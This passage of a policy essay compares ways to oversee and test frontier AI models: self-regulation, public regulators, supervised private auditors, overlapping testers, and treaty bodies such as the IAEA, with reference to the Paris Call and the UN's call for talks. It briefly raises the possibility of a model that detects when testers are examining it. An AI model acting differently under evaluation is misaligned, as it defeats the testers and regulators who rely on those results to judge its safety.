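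American law could also prevent a company from meeting an EU duty, and a stricter test would not resolve the conflict. The export controls of June 2026 cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from Mythos 5. If the Commission had used its legal powers to demand access to a model under such an order, the company could not have obeyed both governments and might have had to withdraw the model from Europe. A similar conflict could arise if the AI Office asked for the results of a classified NSA review, although the EU's code reduces this risk by allowing redactions that national security law requires.

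### How readings spread

Interpreters also copy from one another. Ziosi and colleagues credit California's law with inspiring those of New York and Illinois, but only Illinois added a compulsory audit. The standard that resulted from copying therefore depended on what each legislature was willing to add or give up. Despite this copying, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's AI Act and voluntary frameworks, finds that countries and states still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

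Laws can borrow from industry by referring to its standards, as SB 53 does loosely. Colorado's repealed law gave standards more legal weight, because following NIST's risk management framework or ISO/IEC 42001 formed part of a legal defence. Citing a demanding document raises the standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no tests for dangerous capabilities, so a frontier testing law with the same defence could protect a company that had hardly tested for them.

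When companies write one document for several governments, they can carry one jurisdiction's reading of the rules into another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold in the company's current Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a European expectation included in one can become a legal duty in California. If Larkspur copied the code's 20 business days into its Californian framework as a firm promise and then allowed only five, the Attorney General could penalise it.

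Larkspur could avoid this by putting the 20 days in the document it gives the AI Office and publishing a vaguer one in California. A shared framework therefore tends to raise the standard only if the company would rather maintain one document than limit its legal risk.

Regimes still formally recognize one another's documents only in narrow cases. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document, and does so, counts as complying with California's reporting rules. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left this part of SB 53 in place, the office could consider accepting reports made to the new Under Secretary.

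The equivalence requirement stops a company from choosing a much weaker federal rule. It works for incident reports because officials can compare deadlines and definitions. They would find it much harder to decide whether two testing regimes were equivalent when neither specifies how hard testers must try.

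## Should one body have the last word?

Larkspur's managers would have an easier job if one body could make the final decision on whether five days of outside testing was enough. But if that body were wrong, its mistake would affect every developer. People who want a single authority disagree about who it should be, and others would rather keep authority divided.

### Four places to put the authority

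President Trump sided with the developers when he said that AI companies should police themselves. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord they signed with him as "focused mainly on self-regulation". The best argument for self-regulation is that developers see new models first and know sooner when a test has stopped working. A regulator would have to learn much of this from the companies, and its rules might be out of date by the time it did.

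In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues accepted self-regulation as an important first step but thought it unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, although several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They considered a public regulator that would punish developers for breaking safety standards, and one that would require developers to get a licence to deploy a model and possibly even to build it. Licensing is stricter because the developer has to convince the regulator first, instead of the regulator having to find a violation before it can act.

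Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The case for a public agency is that its officials earn nothing from a launch and that voters can remove a government that tolerates too much risk. But Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI.

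A third group would let private experts do the checking under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues favour this partly because they don't want to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement in July 2026. His standards body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. AI companies would pay for it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

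Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested a more competitive version in 2019. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each company must then hire one of these regulators. The government still decides how much risk is acceptable, while the private regulators compete to find better methods.

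The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for several interpreters in 1969. He argued that overlapping agencies, which reformers usually call wasteful, can make government more reliable because one may catch what another misses. AI adds a practical reason, since models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI (cited in AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). A laboratory in London or Washington could easily miss a failure that testers in Bridgetown would notice quickly.

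### When the interpreter is captured or uninformed

Under each arrangement, an interpreter may come to serve the companies it judges, which political scientists call capture, or it may lack the expertise or access to judge them.

Developers have the best access to their own models, though they may lack expertise in fields such as virology. But they are judging their own work, so if they have the last word, nobody can correct an interpretation of test results that suits their launch schedule.

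A public regulator can fail when it depends on the company it oversees, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would depend on developers in similar ways unless it had its own expert testers and a legal right to inspect models.

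Private verifiers can pay for scarce specialists more easily than a government can, but they have a stronger motive to please the companies that hire them. Supervising them helps only if the supervisor stays independent too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used leaked information about which of its audits the US audit regulator planned to inspect. Former employees of the regulator had supplied the information. Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on that regulator.

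Whether several interpreters do better depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose that each of three bodies passes a seriously flawed model 20% of the time and objects to a safe one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for release | Chance of passing a flawed model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
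| Two of three must approve | 10% | 3% |
| Any one approval is enough | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from three bodies instead of one makes a flawed model much less likely to get through. But if the developer needs only one approval and can keep asking until one of the three gives it, a flawed model is more than twice as likely to get through as it would be with a single body. A company that chooses its own auditor, as the White House accord allows, is closer to the second situation.

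The errors probably aren't independent either. Testers may share software, rely on the same version of the model or face a model that detects when any of them is testing it. If half of each body's misses came from one shared blind spot, the chance that all three passed a flawed model would be about 10% rather than 0.8%.

Having several groups judge a model is most useful for finding dangers. When two teams get different results, they can compare methods and often find the mistake, but they can't settle a disagreement about acceptable risk that way. So there is a good case for letting many testers look for problems while one public body, answerable to voters and courts, sets the limit. If that body also ran all the tests, its critics would struggle to show that it was wrong, which is the objection to the NSA's double role.

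### Who interprets a treaty

No government can appoint an interpreter for all the others. They would have to agree on one, and no treaty yet specifies how to test frontier models. Older treaties assign interpretation in four main ways:

| Who interprets | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each state | A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | A state can excuse itself |
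| The parties jointly | In 2001 Canada, Mexico and the US issued a binding note on what "fair and equitable treatment" of investors meant in their trade agreement | One party may block agreement |
| A technical secretariat | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on whether states have diverted nuclear material | It depends on the access that states give it |
| A tribunal | In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled on what counts as whaling for scientific research | It is slow, and the loser may leave the treaty |

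The whaling case resembles a dispute about adequate testing. The whaling convention lets each government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had issued them for a programme in the Antarctic. Australia argued that the programme was really commercial whaling. The Court asked whether the programme's design, including the number of whales Japan planned to kill, was reasonable for its stated aims, and avoided deciding what good science is. It ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify.

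A court could examine a developer's tests in the same way. It wouldn't need to know the ideal amount of elicitation to see that an afternoon of prompting could not achieve the company's stated aim of imitating a skilled attacker. But Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, so even a clear ruling may not constrain a state that prefers to leave the treaty.

### What nuclear inspectors conclude

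People who want an international AI regulator often cite the IAEA. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then count and weigh it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work with an agreed threshold called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics have long argued that a skilled team would need less, so the number is partly a convention. But inspectors in different countries can all use it, and no similar standard exists for elicitation, the work of drawing out what an AI model can do.

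Each year the agency's staff draw a conclusion about each country's nuclear material. If the country has accepted only the basic agreement, they can conclude at most that the material it declared remained in peaceful use. If it has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, they may be able to conclude that all its nuclear material did. The agency introduced the protocol in 1997, after learning that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking what it had declared. An AI auditor who sees only the models a company chooses to show could likewise miss others.

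The agency's staff do the measuring, but its board, on which 35 governments sit, has the last word on whether a country has broken its obligations. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. The standard agreement sends many other disputes about its meaning to arbitration but excludes the board's findings of non-compliance.

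The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a model's capability score depends on how hard the testers tried. Stealing plutonium reduces the stockpile, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything. The inspectors also do a different job from AI testers, because they check whether a country has diverted material to weapons and leave national regulators to decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run.

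The treaty's exemptions are an even bigger problem. It doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these inspections, although all five have volunteered some of their facilities. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. If an AI inspection system copied these exemptions, inspection would be voluntary for the countries where it matters most.

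### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the latest text that both governments and leading developers have endorsed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as its first signatories. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the original list, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

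The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

The paragraph for developers is much weaker. They agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside testing could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practice.

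The declaration, as published by the Dutch government, gives national authorities the main role in interpreting safety standards but doesn't say who decides when outside testing is appropriate. Unless a national authority has the legal power to decide that, the developer will. The declaration doesn't create an international body to interpret the standards. It gives the existing network of testing institutes a role in making results comparable, but no power to rule on them.

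The Élysée and Dutch versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. The omission is awkward, but it has no legal effect because the declaration is voluntary. It would matter a great deal in a treaty, which normally specifies the authentic text.

Macron wants to make agreement with the declaration's principles a condition of market access. That would make the obligation much stronger, and the authorities controlling access to each market would have to decide what "appropriate" means.

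### The UN call

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start talks on a framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing governments to act.

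He was speaking at a summit in Barbados where small countries asked for a say in rules they rarely help write. Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a frontier model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". A country with that condition in its contracts could act on its own judgment about safety without waiting for an international body, if developers still wanted to sell there.

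According to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Guterres said that no single approach to AI risks suits every country, and he asked for comparable evaluations, common terminology and stronger local testing. This fits a system with many testers and shared methods.

His call is a request to negotiate, so it gives nobody the power to interpret anything. It also leaves open who would provide the independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council to use two existing UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them the same evidence. When the General Assembly created both in August 2025, it limited the panel to non-prescriptive reports. The panel could explain what a test can detect, but it would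 need a new mandate to rule that a developer had tested too little.

### Who would write an international standard?

Several people have proposed filling this gap. In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. That September, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline now less than four weeks away. They wanted strong enforcement but did not settle who should provide it.

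The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want one body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. OpenAI has separately asked Washington to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan.

A US-led body would have practical advantages, since most of the strongest models come from American companies and the US government can already compel them to cooperate. It could also influence foreign developers that wanted American customers. But other governments would have little reason to treat its decisions as neutral, especially when it judged Chinese models or approved an American one that Europeans considered unsafe. A Chinese-led body in Shanghai would face the same suspicion.

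Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a standard it didn't want to follow.
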